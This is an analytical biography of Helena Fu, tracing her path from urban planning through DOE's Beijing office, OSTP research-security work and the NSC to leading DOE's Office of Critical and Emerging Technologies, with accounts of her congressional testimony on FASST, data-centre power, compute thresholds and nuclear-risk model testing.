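# Helena Fu: career in energy policy and technology leadership at the US Department of Energy

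## Education and posts up to 2023 in official biographies

Helena Fu is a US federal official who moved from city planning to energy diplomacy and then to technology policy. She represented the US Department of Energy in Beijing and worked at the White House on protecting publicly funded research. In December 2023 she became the first director of the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates its work on AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors. She also became the department's chief AI officer, responsible for coordinating its use of AI and managing the risks. The Hill wrote in a January 2024 profile, *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department*, that the technologies she oversees could bring both promising innovation and serious risks.

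The Department of Energy (DOE) makes energy policy and looks after the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and 17 national laboratories. Its Office of Science is the largest single supporter of basic research in the physical sciences in the United States. Fu has also worked for two bodies that serve the president directly, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council (NSC). OSTP, which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and coordinates the agencies that pay for research. Much of that coordination goes through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body whose subcommittees bring agency officials together. The NSC is the president's forum for foreign and security policy, and its staff prepare decisions that involve several departments.

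### Three biographies

Most of the public information about Fu's career before 2023 comes from three official biographies. They are undated, but the current job listed in each shows roughly when it was written. The oldest, *Helena Fu*, is a profile on performance.gov, a government website about federal management, and describes her as a "2019 fellow" and a senior adviser at DOE. The second, the Department of Energy's *Helena Fu*, comes from the Office of Science, where she was by then a director. The latest, also the Department of Energy's and also titled *Helena Fu*, lists her as director of the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, so it dates from December 2023 or later.

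Officials usually supply or approve their own official biographies. A biography on an agency's website is good evidence of the post its subject held at the time, since the agency is the employer and colleagues would notice a false title. It is fair evidence that the earlier posts existed, but weak evidence of what the subject achieved in them, because a phrase like "responsible for leading" describes a duty and omits everyone who shared it. The three biographies are not independent evidence, since all of them describe the Beijing posting in nearly the same words and probably derive from one text. The Southeastern Quantum Conference's *Helena Fu*, an event page from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, repeats the latest version word for word, so it adds no confirmation. Documents written for another purpose, such as a committee roster or a company's press release, provide better support, and they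 exist for several of Fu's posts.

The biographies differ mostly in what they omit. Only the latest includes the NSC post, and it leaves out the senior adviser job and two early fellowships. It runs backwards from the NSC through the Office of Science and OSTP to Beijing, but it gives dates only for Beijing and does not make the order of the other posts clear. The Office of Science biography places OSTP before her directorship in that office and does not mention the NSC, presumably because she had not yet taken that job.

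| Period | Degree or post | Basis of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | B.S. in urban studies and planning, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | None |
| Unknown | Master's in environmental and natural resource policy, Harvard Kennedy School | None |
| Unknown | Fellowships at Milan's Urban Center and the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | None |
| Unknown | Consultant, ICF International | None |
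| By November 2010, until 2012 at the latest | AECOM, China | Press release; start of the next post |
| 2012–2018 | US Embassy, Beijing: deputy, later energy attaché and head of the DOE China Office | Two biographies |
| From 2018 | Senior adviser on international cooperation for the Office of Science | Inference |
| October 2018 – September 2019 | White House Leadership Development fellow, at OSTP | Announcement and programme rules |
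| Between May 2019 and January 2021 | Co-chair for OSTP of the Subcommittee on Research Security | Earliest possible date; committee roster |
| Between 2021 and 2023 | Director of international science cooperation and trusted research, Office of Science | Inference |
| Between 2021 and 2023 | Director for technology and national security, NSC | Inference |

### Planning and consultancy

All three biographies list the same two degrees. According to the fellowship biography, Fu had "over 16 years of experience" managing projects. Counting back from 2018 puts the start of her career in about 2002.

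Only the Office of Science biography lists Fu's two early fellowships, at the City of Milan's Urban Center and at the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs British legislators on scientific questions. At the consulting firm ICF International, she supported federal and state programmes in environment, energy and transport, according to the latest biography.

Fu's time at AECOM, a large engineering and design company, is the only part of the official account that does not quite match an outside document. The two older biographies describe Fu as director of the company's China Sustainability Center. One credits her with building and leading a team that planned sustainable urban development, the other with developing a new line of business in planning for cities across Asia. But in a press release of 16 November, AECOM (2010) reported that the centre had opened in June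 under Fengyu Li. The release gives Fu's title as "director of sustainability, China" and describes her working with colleagues and outside partners on whether electric vehicles were feasible in the country. The centre was a commercial venture, and Li said its research would be used to write proposals and win business.

Both accounts can be true if Fu took over the centre between November 2010 and her move to the embassy in 2012. Or the biographies may have merged two similar titles. No dated document shows a change of leadership, and the latest biography omits the centre, mentioning only "award-winning environmental planning projects" at AECOM.

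### Beijing, 2012–2018

Fu joined DOE's office in the US Embassy in Beijing as deputy in 2012 and later became its head, with the title of energy attaché. The two biographies that describe the promotion don't give its year. They also give slightly different versions of Fu's first title, "Deputy for Clean Energy" and "Deputy Director". The difference probably means little, since the US-China Business Council's *Kaitlin Oujo*, a speaker's profile of another official in the same office, lists that official as both "Energy Attaché" and "Deputy Director".

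As head of the office, Fu led a team responsible for advancing American security and economic interests in energy, science and technology, nuclear security and nonproliferation. The Singapore FinTech Festival's *Stephanie Duran*, a profile of another head of the office, describes how the attaché supported policies and initiatives towards China for both DOE and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the warheads and works to keep nuclear material from those who would misuse it. The post therefore involved selling and sharing energy technology as well as guarding against nuclear risks, in a country that was both a partner and a rival.

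Contact between the two governments included a US visit to China in April 2015. The deputy energy secretary, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, and the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, spent four days in Beijing with a trade delegation before going on to Shanghai, according to the Department of Energy's *Deputy Secretary Sherwood-Randall Meets Key Government Officials in Beijing* (2015). The Department of Commerce's *Secretary Pritzker and Deputy Energy Secretary Sherwood-Randall Meet with Chinese Leadership* (2015) describes the trip as a joint energy mission that included talks on clean energy cooperation.

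The new energy secretary, Rick Perry, met China's science minister, Wan Gang, on 5 June 2017. According to *Minister Wan Meets with U.S. Energy Secretary Rick Perry* (2017), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, they discussed international clean energy meetings, an electric vehicle initiative, and the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center, a joint programme to encourage shared research and bring new technology into use faster in both countries. A Department of Energy web page from the period lists Robert Marlay, head of the department's office for international science collaboration, as the center's American director, so the embassy office did not run the programme.

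DOE and China's National Energy Administration also held a clean coal forum in West Virginia in November 2017, one of a series held every two years, according to the Department of Energy's *ASFE Steven Winberg Speaks at U.S.–China Clean Coal Industry Forum* (2017). These events show that the cooperation Fu's office existed to support continued after the change of president in January 2017, but they do not show what she did at any of them. The dates in her biographies indicate that she stayed on after the change as well.

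### The 2019 fellowship

Fu was a 2019 fellow of the White House Leadership Development Program, which lends senior civil servants to projects that cut across agencies. *White House Leadership Development Program Announces 2019 Cohort Fellows* (31 August 2018) lists her among the 19 members of the fourth cohort and gives her title at DOE as "Supervisory Foreign Affairs Specialist". That looks like a personnel classification, and "Senior Advisor", the title in her fellowship biography, was probably the everyday name for the same job. In that role, she led the development of international cooperation policy for the Office of Science.

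The White House Leadership Development Program's *WHLDP Program Manual* (2021) describes how such a year works, though for a slightly later cohort. Applicants must be career officials at grade GS-15, the top of the general federal pay scale, or its equivalent. The programme prepares them for the Senior Executive Service, the top managers above that grade, but does not guarantee them a place in it. Fellows spend about four fifths of their time on an assignment outside their own agency and largely outside their own subject, and the rest in training. They have no formal authority over the agencies they coordinate.

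According to the manual, a fellowship runs for one year from 1 October, when the federal budget year begins, so a 2019 fellow served from October 2018 to September 2019. The home agency keeps paying the fellow's salary, which would explain how Fu's profile could call her both a "2019 fellow" and a current DOE adviser. She therefore probably became an adviser in 2018, soon after her time in Beijing.

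Her assignment was at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). *Resources to Unleash American Entrepreneurship*, an undated OSTP project sheet, lists her as "White House Leadership Development Fellow, OSTP" and as one of the project's two contacts. The project aimed to get developers to build tools that founders of technology companies could use to find federal help, which was then scattered across many agencies and websites. The sheet suggests open data for these tools, including records of small-business research grants and a DOE service that connects companies with the national laboratories. The project was meant to reach founders outside the three states that, according to the sheet, had received 80% of American venture capital.

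The other people named on the sheet suggest that it dates from the fellowship year. Its sponsor was Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy. He had the same title in June 2019 in *Improve Transfer of Federally-Funded Technologies from Lab-to-Market* (2019), a progress report on a government-wide effort to turn federal research into products. Fu's fellow contact, Jennifer Shieh, opened a conference that month as assistant director for entrepreneurship at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), according to the office's *Summary of the 2019 NSTC Conference Building Bridges Across the S&T Enterprise* (2019). Fu may have been a formal member of the lab-to-market team, since the manual lists that effort among past placements and Kratsios was one of the effort's two leaders, but no document shows that she was. The sheet does corroborate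 the statement in her Office of Science biography that she "supported efforts to promote entrepreneurship" at OSTP.

### Research security and NSPM-33

Fu's better-known work at OSTP was on research security, the protection of publicly funded research from theft, undisclosed foreign ties and misuse. Agencies had been finding scientists who took American grants while hiding foreign money, appointments or even a second laboratory abroad. By September 2020 the National Institutes of Health had concerns about more than 200 scientists, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommended Practices for Strengthening the Security and Integrity of America's S&T Research* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* describes OSTP's efforts to coordinate and standardise policies that separate agencies had begun ad hoc.

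Keiser (2020) told university administrators in *U.S. Government Action to Protect Research Security and Integrity* that the council formed a joint committee on the research environment in May 2019. The committee's Subcommittee on Research Security was meant to protect American research while preserving the openness it depends on. Fu cannot have co-chaired the subcommittee before May 2019, more than halfway through her fellowship year. She was still on its roster for OSTP in January 2021, about fifteen months after the fellowship should have ended, but it is unclear on what terms she stayed.

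That same month the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, or NSPM-33. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* (2021), dated 14 January, names China among the governments that exploit open research, and it relies above all on disclosure. It gave agencies twelve months to require lead researchers and other key staff on federal grants to report:

- their employers and affiliations;
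- all other support for their research, including support in kind;
- their positions and appointments, paid or unpaid;
- any part in a foreign government's talent recruitment programme.

The same duty applies to officials who manage grants and to researchers in federal laboratories, including the contractor-operated ones DOE relies on. Peer reviewers and members of advisory committees must report everything on the list except other support. Talent recruitment programmes, through which a state recruits scientists from abroad, are often legitimate, but some have told participants to conceal their membership. The memorandum therefore directs agencies to forbid federal employees who take part in research from joining these programmes, though it allows exemptions.

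Universities and other institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support must also certify that they run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, insider threats and, where appropriate, export controls. A person who breaks the disclosure rules can lose a grant, a federal job or eligibility for further funding, and in some cases may be prosecuted.

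Fu's latest biography describes her as "responsible for leading development of research security policy", culminating in NSPM-33. A National Science and Technology Council report credits the subcommittee she co-chaired with recommendations that went into the memorandum. The subcommittee developed them with NSC staff after hearing from agencies, universities, companies and scientific societies. Its five co-chairs were Fu and Aaron Miles of OSTP, Steve Binkley of DOE, Rebecca Keiser of the National Science Foundation and Mike Lauer of the National Institutes of Health. The evidence supports a leading part in the preparatory work, shared with at least four others, but does not show that she wrote the memorandum. The Office of Science biography, which mentions her co-chairmanship but not NSPM-33, is closer to what the roster can confirm.

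The policy remained in place after the administration changed six days later. Lander, President Biden's science adviser, took up the memorandum that August in *Clear Rules for Research Security and Researcher Responsibility* (2021) and committed to both security and openness.

### The Office of Science and the National Security Council

After OSTP, Fu became director of international science and technology cooperation and trusted research in the Office of Science. Her biography there describes her as "joining" the office, but she had already made policy for it as a senior adviser in 2018. None of the biographies describes her duties as director, but the title suggests the job combined her two previous subjects, working with foreign scientists and protecting research from foreign interference.

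She then moved to the NSC staff as director for technology and national security, where she worked on "strategic technology cooperation with allies and partners". An NSC director works on a team under a senior director. According to Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021), the senior director for this subject in February 2021 was Tarun Chhabra, and his team was one of many that were to include China in their work. Fu's six years in Beijing would have been an obvious qualification, though no source gives the reason for her selection.

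Neither post has a firm date. Fu was still on the OSTP roster in January 2021 and took up her new office at DOE in December 2023, so she held both posts between those dates. No dated document shows when she moved from one to the other.

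## The 2023 appointment and the move to AI in announcements and interviews

Fu had already left the NSC when DOE announced her new office in December 2023. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she was by then senior adviser to the department's under secretary for science and innovation, a job that none of the three biographies mentions. DOE therefore picked the office's first director from the staff of the under secretary who would oversee it. No announcement or interview explains how DOE chose her.

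### The executive order

Both posts she took on that month stem from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, as Taylor noted in *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (2023). The order gave directives to more than 20 federal agencies, with deadlines of between 30 days and a year, according to Fu's slides for a science advisory committee, *DOE’s Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Department of Energy, 2024).

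The full text, in the Federal Register (2023), gave the energy secretary 180 days to carry out five tasks under the heading of climate resilience and clean energy. Four concerned the uses of AI: a public report on how it could improve the electricity grid, tools for building AI models for science, joint work on AI against climate risks, and wider access to the department's computers for outside partners. The fifth was to set up an office to coordinate the development of AI and similar technologies across DOE's programmes and laboratories.

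Dabbs (2023) wrote in an early press report, *DOE launches AI office*, that the order tasked the office with leading the development of AI to address climate risks and speed up clean energy projects. But the order assigns those aims to the secretary, working with outside partners, and tasks the office only with coordination.

DOE named Fu to the other post, chief AI officer, before the White House budget office had issued guidance on the role. The budget office had 150 days to tell agencies what the job involved, and agencies then had 60 days to fill it. The guidance came out on 28 March 2024, which put the deadline in late May, more than five months after DOE named Fu.

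### The office and its predecessor

DOE opened CET on 12 December 2023, six weeks after the order. According to MeriTalk, the office was to be the department's single point of contact on four fields, including AI and semiconductors. It would apply DOE's expertise in these fields to problems in science, energy and security, and coordinate the department's interests in them to inform policy. It would also partner with industry and universities to bring new technology to market sooner.

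Fu told The Hill that the office would not do research itself. She also said DOE's AI research projects were hard to quantify, although the department spent a billion dollars a year on technology that makes AI possible. This may help explain why the department would want a coordinator.

Before CET, the department had another office for coordinating AI. Energy secretary Rick Perry set up the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office in September 2019 as the "coordinating hub" for AI across the department, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019). Just after CET opened, a spokesperson confirmed that DOE had dissolved the older office. Much of its work went to the Office of Science and the Office of the Chief Information Officer, according to FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office’s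 work transferred to other agency subgroups*. Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer, became the department's "responsible AI official", a role that DOE's chief information officer had described, before filling it, as covering the information technology side of AI.

A year later, in December 2024, Fu gave a simpler account of the succession to Latitude Media, an energy news outlet. She said that the first Trump administration had created an AI office at DOE and that CET was "the growth of that prior effort to technologies beyond AI". This describes the purpose fairly, since both offices existed to coordinate, but it leaves out the two other parts of the department that the spokesperson had named as the main successors to the work. The timing may have influenced her answer. Trump had just won the presidential election and had said he would revoke Biden's order, so Fu had good reason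 to mention that the idea dated from his first term.

The department later revived the old name for a different team. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, the team's mission is to set up a "Scientific Superintelligence" laboratory. Fu is not on the staff list.

### What a chief AI officer does

Guidance issued in March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), made the chief AI officer the senior adviser on AI to the head of the agency. The officer had to keep an annual inventory of the agency's AI uses, draw up its AI strategy and run a programme for managing risks, especially where AI could affect people's rights or safety. The officer could also waive some of the minimum safeguards for a particular use.

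At the large departments, the post had to be at the level of the Senior Executive Service or equivalent. Fu's 2019 fellowship was preparation for that level. If DOE followed the rule, she had reached it by May 2024.

Young's rules did not apply to national security systems, most AI used in carrying out research, or government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including national laboratories. As chief AI officer, Fu was therefore responsible mainly for the department's own everyday use of AI. Her influence over the laboratories came through CET, which also led the development of AI governance for them, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies*. Together, the two posts gave her a view of the whole department.

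### How a planner came to lead on AI

Fu gave all her interviews on the subject while she held the two posts. They are good evidence of how she saw the job and what she wanted from it, but not of whether the office achieved anything, because she was describing her own work and speaking for her employer.

Fu spoke most directly about her qualifications in a January 2024 interview with The Hill. She said it would be wrong to claim expertise in the technologies themselves. "My expertise is systems thinking," she said, meaning bringing the different parts of the department together. She did not say that she had learned systems thinking as a planner, but the reporter mentioned her background in urban and environmental planning just before these remarks, which suggests a link. Planners do have to consider how transport, housing, energy and land affect one another.

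Fu moved from planning to AI by way of technology policy, where she worked for several years before she had a title with AI in it. In 2019 the Department of Energy fellowship biography still called her an "environmental planner, energy policy analyst, and foreign affairs specialist". She then worked on research security at OSTP and technology cooperation at the NSC. In those posts she also had to get agreement among agencies or governments that did not answer to her, and CET had to do much the same with DOE's programmes and laboratories. This link between her earlier work and her AI role is inferred from the jobs, though it fits what Fu said about herself.

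Young's guidance, issued two months after the interview, formally required chief AI officers to have the "necessary skills, knowledge, training, and expertise" for their duties. Agencies that had already named one had to consider whether that person needed more authority or should be replaced. If an agency gave the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, that person had to have "significant expertise in AI". It is debatable whether this stricter test applied to Fu, who had joined the under secretary's staff before her appointment, but DOE kept her in the post. Most of the duties on Young's list are advice, planning and coordination.

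The only outside opinion of the appointment in the early coverage was favourable. In *The US has a new plan for wielding AI to fight climate*, a Semafor news article, McDonnell (2023) quotes David Sandalow, a climate policy expert at Columbia University, calling Fu "an extremely capable DOE veteran with vast government experience". Sandalow is a former senior DOE official, so his comment is closer to a colleague's reference than to an independent assessment. He praised her knowledge of government and hoped the office would bring AI into every part of DOE's mission, but the article does not quote him on her knowledge of AI.

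Later interviews add little about her career. In May 2024 Fu was a guest on a podcast from the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, which also holds briefings for Congress. The host read out her earlier posts, and the conversation then went straight to the electricity grid. Fu appeared on Nvidia's podcast in November. Kravitz lists the episode's topics in *How the Department of Energy’s AI Initiatives Are Transforming Science, Industry and Government* as CET's four fields, DOE's plans for scientific AI, large language models and the discovery of new materials. The list doesn't include how Fu came to the job. Nvidia makes AI chips, and the episode's page also promotes its products for power companies, so the podcast was a friendly setting for a government official with plans for more AI computing.

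### Priorities

Fu gave McDonnell four early priorities on the day the office opened:

- using AI to help develop nuclear fusion power;
- making supercomputers more energy-efficient, so that AI does not become a major source of greenhouse gases;
- testing AI models for weaknesses that hackers could exploit;
- opening more of DOE's data on physics, energy and climate to scientists and private developers.

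All four rely on laboratories, computers and data that the department already had. Fu talked about these resources in several interviews, usually complaining that few people knew about them. She told McDonnell that DOE needed to get better at "making ourselves known", and she told The Hill that the word "energy" in its name hid much of its other work. On the May podcast, she said that DOE ran the world's fastest supercomputer and that its early investments with industry had helped produce components of the chips behind the current AI boom.

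Fu was more guarded about military uses. She told The Hill that AI could help detect the spread of weapons. When the reporter asked whether DOE would use it to make weapons more precise, she answered only that the aim was to "accelerate timelines for many things".

At the time of the podcast, DOE had just published the grid report that the order required and had announced a project to apply language models to environmental impact statements. Fu, a former environmental consultant, described the statements as documents of 200 or 300 pages that consultants spend a lot of time on and that then sit on a shelf.

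She also said that DOE had already passed the order's target of training 500 new AI researchers by 2025. The order had asked for a pilot programme to build on existing training schemes, so the total depends on which trainees the department counted, which Fu did not specify.

When asked how her office was handling the energy that AI consumes, Fu replied that this was a matter for the whole department, not her office specifically. She mentioned a study of data centre demand at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a review by the secretary's advisory board and efficiency research in several other offices. Elsewhere in the conversation, she credited colleagues with work on cybersecurity and jobs. Her answers were modest and accurate for a coordinator, but they make it difficult to tell which results belong to CET.

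Fu was more optimistic about energy demand that July. At an event held by Axios (2024), she called it a "golden moment" to match data centres' need for power with technology companies' promises to buy clean electricity. The growth of AI could then help pay for clean energy that the country wanted anyway. This would require the companies to keep their promises and enough clean power to be available when the data centres need it.

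### Regulation

Fu said in both of her first interviews that CET would not regulate AI. She told McDonnell that DOE would look for vulnerabilities and possible abuses and pass its findings to other agencies. As a research agency, it would supply the "meat and bones of what could go into regulation", which she thought was likely. In her interview with The Hill, she named the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as partners in working out "model guardrails".

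This division of labour suited DOE, which had the scientists and computers to test AI models. It was also politically convenient, because an office with no power to make rules was harder to accuse of overregulation. The day after CET opened, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warned that parts of Biden's order were heading towards European "overregulation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*.

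Science and regulation are less separate than Fu's description suggests, because whoever decides which dangers to test for, and how to measure them, has much influence over the rules that follow. Lorenzo Saa of Clarity AI, which sells AI software for sustainability planning, saw this as an advantage. He told McDonnell that the office could help keep the technical details of American rules in line with Europe's, so that companies would not have to follow two completely different sets.

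### After the 2024 election

Trump's victory put the office's future in doubt, because its mandate came from an order he had promised to revoke. When an interviewer asked about the mood at DOE at a Latitude Media event in December 2024, Fu described it as "urgency and purpose" and said the department was involved both in using AI for energy and in finding energy for AI. She did not comment on the threat to the order. Charles Yang, a policy adviser who appeared with her, came closer, saying the staff were "all reading the same news".

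The interviewer also asked about the Trump transition team's talk of a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons. Fu said that the comparison's scale and urgency resonated with her. She explained scale as the need to move quickly and in a big way, and saw urgency both in putting AI to use and in meeting energy demand from AI and American manufacturing. She said DOE was already trying to do these things. She did not discuss the original project's secrecy or military purpose. Yang recalled that DOE traces its origins to the project and took the comparison as a case for public investment.

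In July Fu presented data centres as a way to speed up clean energy, but in the published excerpts from December she spoke of prosperity, national security and growing demand, and did not mention clean energy or the climate. Latitude Media had shortened the conversation, so she may have mentioned them in the parts it cut. Leaving them out would also be natural for an official who expected to be working for a new administration within weeks.

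## The director's work as described to Congress

Fu testified to Congress twice as director of CET. She appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 December 2023, the day after DOE announced her appointment, and before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on 12 September 2024. Her written statements show mainly what DOE wanted Congress to hear, because prepared testimony sets out an administration's position and the White House budget office normally clears it in advance. Her replies to questions are better evidence of how well she knew the work, although she was still speaking for her employer, as she was in her interviews.

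### The case made to the House

The House hearing was the full committee's first on AI, according to Axios (2023). The other two witnesses came from the Commerce Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Hearing on "Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation"*, 2023).

Fu mentions her office only once in her written statement, near the end, when she says DOE is "standing up a new office" to coordinate. She spends the rest making the case for the department. As of December 2023, according to *Testimony of Helena Fu* (Fu, 2023), DOE ran four of the world's ten fastest publicly tested supercomputers, including Frontier, the fastest. It also had 34 user facilities (large scientific instruments open to outside researchers), and its laboratories employed more than 70,000 people. DOE could therefore offer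 the computers, data and skilled staff that AI development requires.

The staff figure is doubtful. Nine months later, Fu (2024) told the Senate in *Testimony of Helena Fu* that the same group of "scientists, engineers, researchers, and support personnel" numbered over 40,000. The laboratories can hardly have lost 30,000 people in between, so DOE probably changed how it counted staff, but neither statement explains the difference.

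The House statement gives three reasons why industry cannot handle the risks of AI alone:

- Companies cannot know all the relevant threats, because much of that information belongs to the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment.
- Companies invest according to markets and customers, while government can help limit harm to everyone else.
- American companies now face rival states with large resources and a wish to overtake them.

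The point about secret information applies most specifically to DOE, which designs nuclear weapons and has its own intelligence office. The point about markets would justify a role for almost any public body. Foreign competition is a reason to support American industry, but it does not show that industry cannot manage risk.

Fu described a very broad range of AI risks to the House, including threats to personal safety, privacy and civil liberties, bias, and the manipulation of information and markets. She also listed autonomous, biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber weapons. The executive order gave DOE a narrower set of tasks. The department was to help test AI models, evaluate whether people could misuse them to make weapons, and assess AI's risks to critical infrastructure.

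In her spoken answers that day, Fu agreed that private companies needed room to lead on innovation, according to the Washington Examiner. She said DOE should concentrate on training models with scientific data, understanding how "black box" models work, and using them in classified settings. A black box model is one whose inner workings even its developers cannot readily explain. She also said AI could help grid operators manage a more complex system but would make electricity demand less stable. On fusion, she said AI had helped researchers predict when ignition might happen, which saved time and testing costs.

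### FASST

By September 2024 DOE had a plan for using its resources, called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The department would prepare its scientific data for use in AI, build more powerful computers, and train "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It would then apply the models to problems such as controlling the grid, finding critical minerals and modernising nuclear weapons. Some of the work would be open to outside scientists and some would be classified.

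During a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, Senator Angus King of Maine asked ChatGPT for a poem about the committee and read it out. The poem mentioned a senator from Texas, though the committee had none. According to the hearing transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), Fu used the poem in an unscripted answer to explain why DOE did not want to rely on commercial models. She said developers had trained those models on text people had put on the internet, whereas FASST would use scientific data that came from sources DOE could trust and followed the laws of mathematics, biology or physics. She called running the grid a "very, very high-consequence use-case", where a mistake could turn off the lights.

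This argument about data is sensible, but a model trained on accurate measurements can still fail in conditions those measurements do not cover. An operator would therefore have to test it before letting it control a grid. King replied that he was assuming the data was trustworthy and asked whether AI could make the grid more efficient. Fu said it could.

Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another witness, said people underestimated how much work it took to organise and label scientific data before a model could learn from it. He called this work the least exciting and most important part of FASST.

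Joe Manchin, the committee's chair, and Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had introduced a bill to authorise FASST. Manchin said it would create AI research hubs at the laboratories, check the safety of new language models and set up a programme to evaluate security risks. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron signed a letter of support. All five make or design computer hardware and stood to gain from a public programme that needed a lot of it.

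The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. DOE's later AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission, is instead based on a November 2025 executive order.

### Duplication between agencies

Several senators asked whether DOE was paying for work that other agencies already did. Manchin asked about the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities. Fu said that NSF trained people and gave grants, while DOE was a "capability organization" that used large teams and facilities to solve particular problems. When Manchin asked whether Congress had paid NSF to recreate what DOE already had, she avoided criticising NSF and said that DOE had kept its Summit supercomputer running longer so that researchers could use it through an NSF-led pilot programme. When he asked again, she repeated that the two roles were complementary.

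King raised the same worry about quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations that ordinary computers cannot. He asked Fu for an assurance and told her she need not go into detail. "We are not duplicating," she replied, and named the White House office that coordinates quantum research across the government. She added that only DOE could provide some of the large facilities.

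Preventing duplication was one of Fu's main responsibilities, so these answers matter, but they do not prove much. She gave one good example of cooperation, and Gleason, whose laboratory houses Summit, confirmed it. Neither senator asked for a list of overlapping projects or their cost.

### Power for data centres

Davidson (2024) reported in *Senators question DOE on AI, data center energy use* that senators pressed DOE on competition with China and the strain that AI puts on the grid. Manchin, of the coal state West Virginia, worried that power stations were closing faster than companies could replace them. Fu listed the grants, loans, tax credits and technical help that DOE could offer and agreed that the grid had to be resilient, but she did not comment on the closures.

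Fu told Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada that demand from data centres was doubling from a very low base, but that the problem was local, because a single centre needs a lot of power and its owners want it quickly. She said DOE would bring together the people concerned in the areas of fastest growth. Its Savannah River laboratory had also asked for information about siting data centres on federal land.

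Fu did not mention clean energy in either answer, although her written statement to the Senate refers to it several times. It is also absent from the published excerpts of her December interview. The change of government cannot fully explain the omission, because the Senate hearing came before the election. She may have been choosing arguments that would appeal to both parties.

### Uses in Alaska

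Murkowski asked what AI could do for Alaska. She talked about thawing permafrost, the search for minerals and a recent deadly landslide in Ketchikan, her home town. On the day of the slide, six to eight inches of rain fell at the site, but a weather station about half a mile away recorded less than two. She asked who had the data and whether scientists could get it.

Fu replied by describing work at several laboratories. Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge were using satellite and sensor data to study changes in the Arctic. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory was planning energy systems that could reduce remote communities' use of expensive diesel. Sandia was working on AI to monitor pipelines and other infrastructure in places that inspectors cannot easily reach.

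Fu also said that DOE had already converted millions of pages of environmental reviews into a form that AI tools could use, and that FASST could do the same for climate and energy records and "knit them together". She did not say how AI might have helped in Ketchikan, and she left minerals to another witness, Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures. But she answered a long, loosely worded question by matching local problems to particular laboratories.

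### Measuring what an AI model can do

Senator John Hoeven of North Dakota asked how to tell which country was ahead in AI. Earlier in the hearing, Manchin had displayed a chart on which China led the United States in AI, with 37% of high-quality research papers to 13%. He described the figures as a measure of capability, but shares of papers are a poor guide to whose AI systems work best.

Fu answered by citing the threshold in the executive order, which required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. She described this number as "the amount of power" used in training, probably meaning "computing power", a common shorthand. The number counts the arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications, in the whole of a model's training, rather than electricity use or computer speed. An exascale supercomputer like Frontier performs about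 10^18 operations a second, so it would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the threshold. AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which such machines can do faster.

Hoeven objected that this was "just an input". Fu agreed and called it "imperfect", adding that "it's not always the size that counts". She said DOE and other agencies were looking for better measures, including direct tests of what a model can do and the data used in training. The order had given DOE a part in setting the technical conditions for reporting, as Fu had told the House.

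Later evidence supports her. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable in the world. Its chief science officer published the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses how AI companies might limit their own pace. The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A rule that covered only models above the threshold would therefore have missed most of those models.

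The count is still useful despite the disclosure. With the same methods and data, more computing usually produces a better model, and a company can calculate the total before training begins. But methods improve, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the capable models each year. Testing avoids that problem, but it can't be done until a model exists.

### Testing models for nuclear risk

The tests Fu described to Hoeven are known as red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour in a model so that its developers can correct it. At DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration was responsible for this work. It paired data scientists with specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons, who compared different models' capabilities in this field. They tested both open models, which anyone can download, and companies' private ones.

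Outside experts would find this hard because much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. This is a practical example of Fu's earlier argument to the House about secret information. In her statement there, she added that the weapons laboratories were studying how AI might improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear devices, and were working with companies on ways to prevent it.

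Fu told Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado that the tests had begun before the executive order, so CET did not start them. CET connected them with the rest of the government. DOE was working on an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that developed safety tests, to share what the laboratories had learned. Fu gave no results and did not name the models, which is understandable in a public hearing but leaves no way to judge how well the tests worked.

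### Screening researchers at the laboratories

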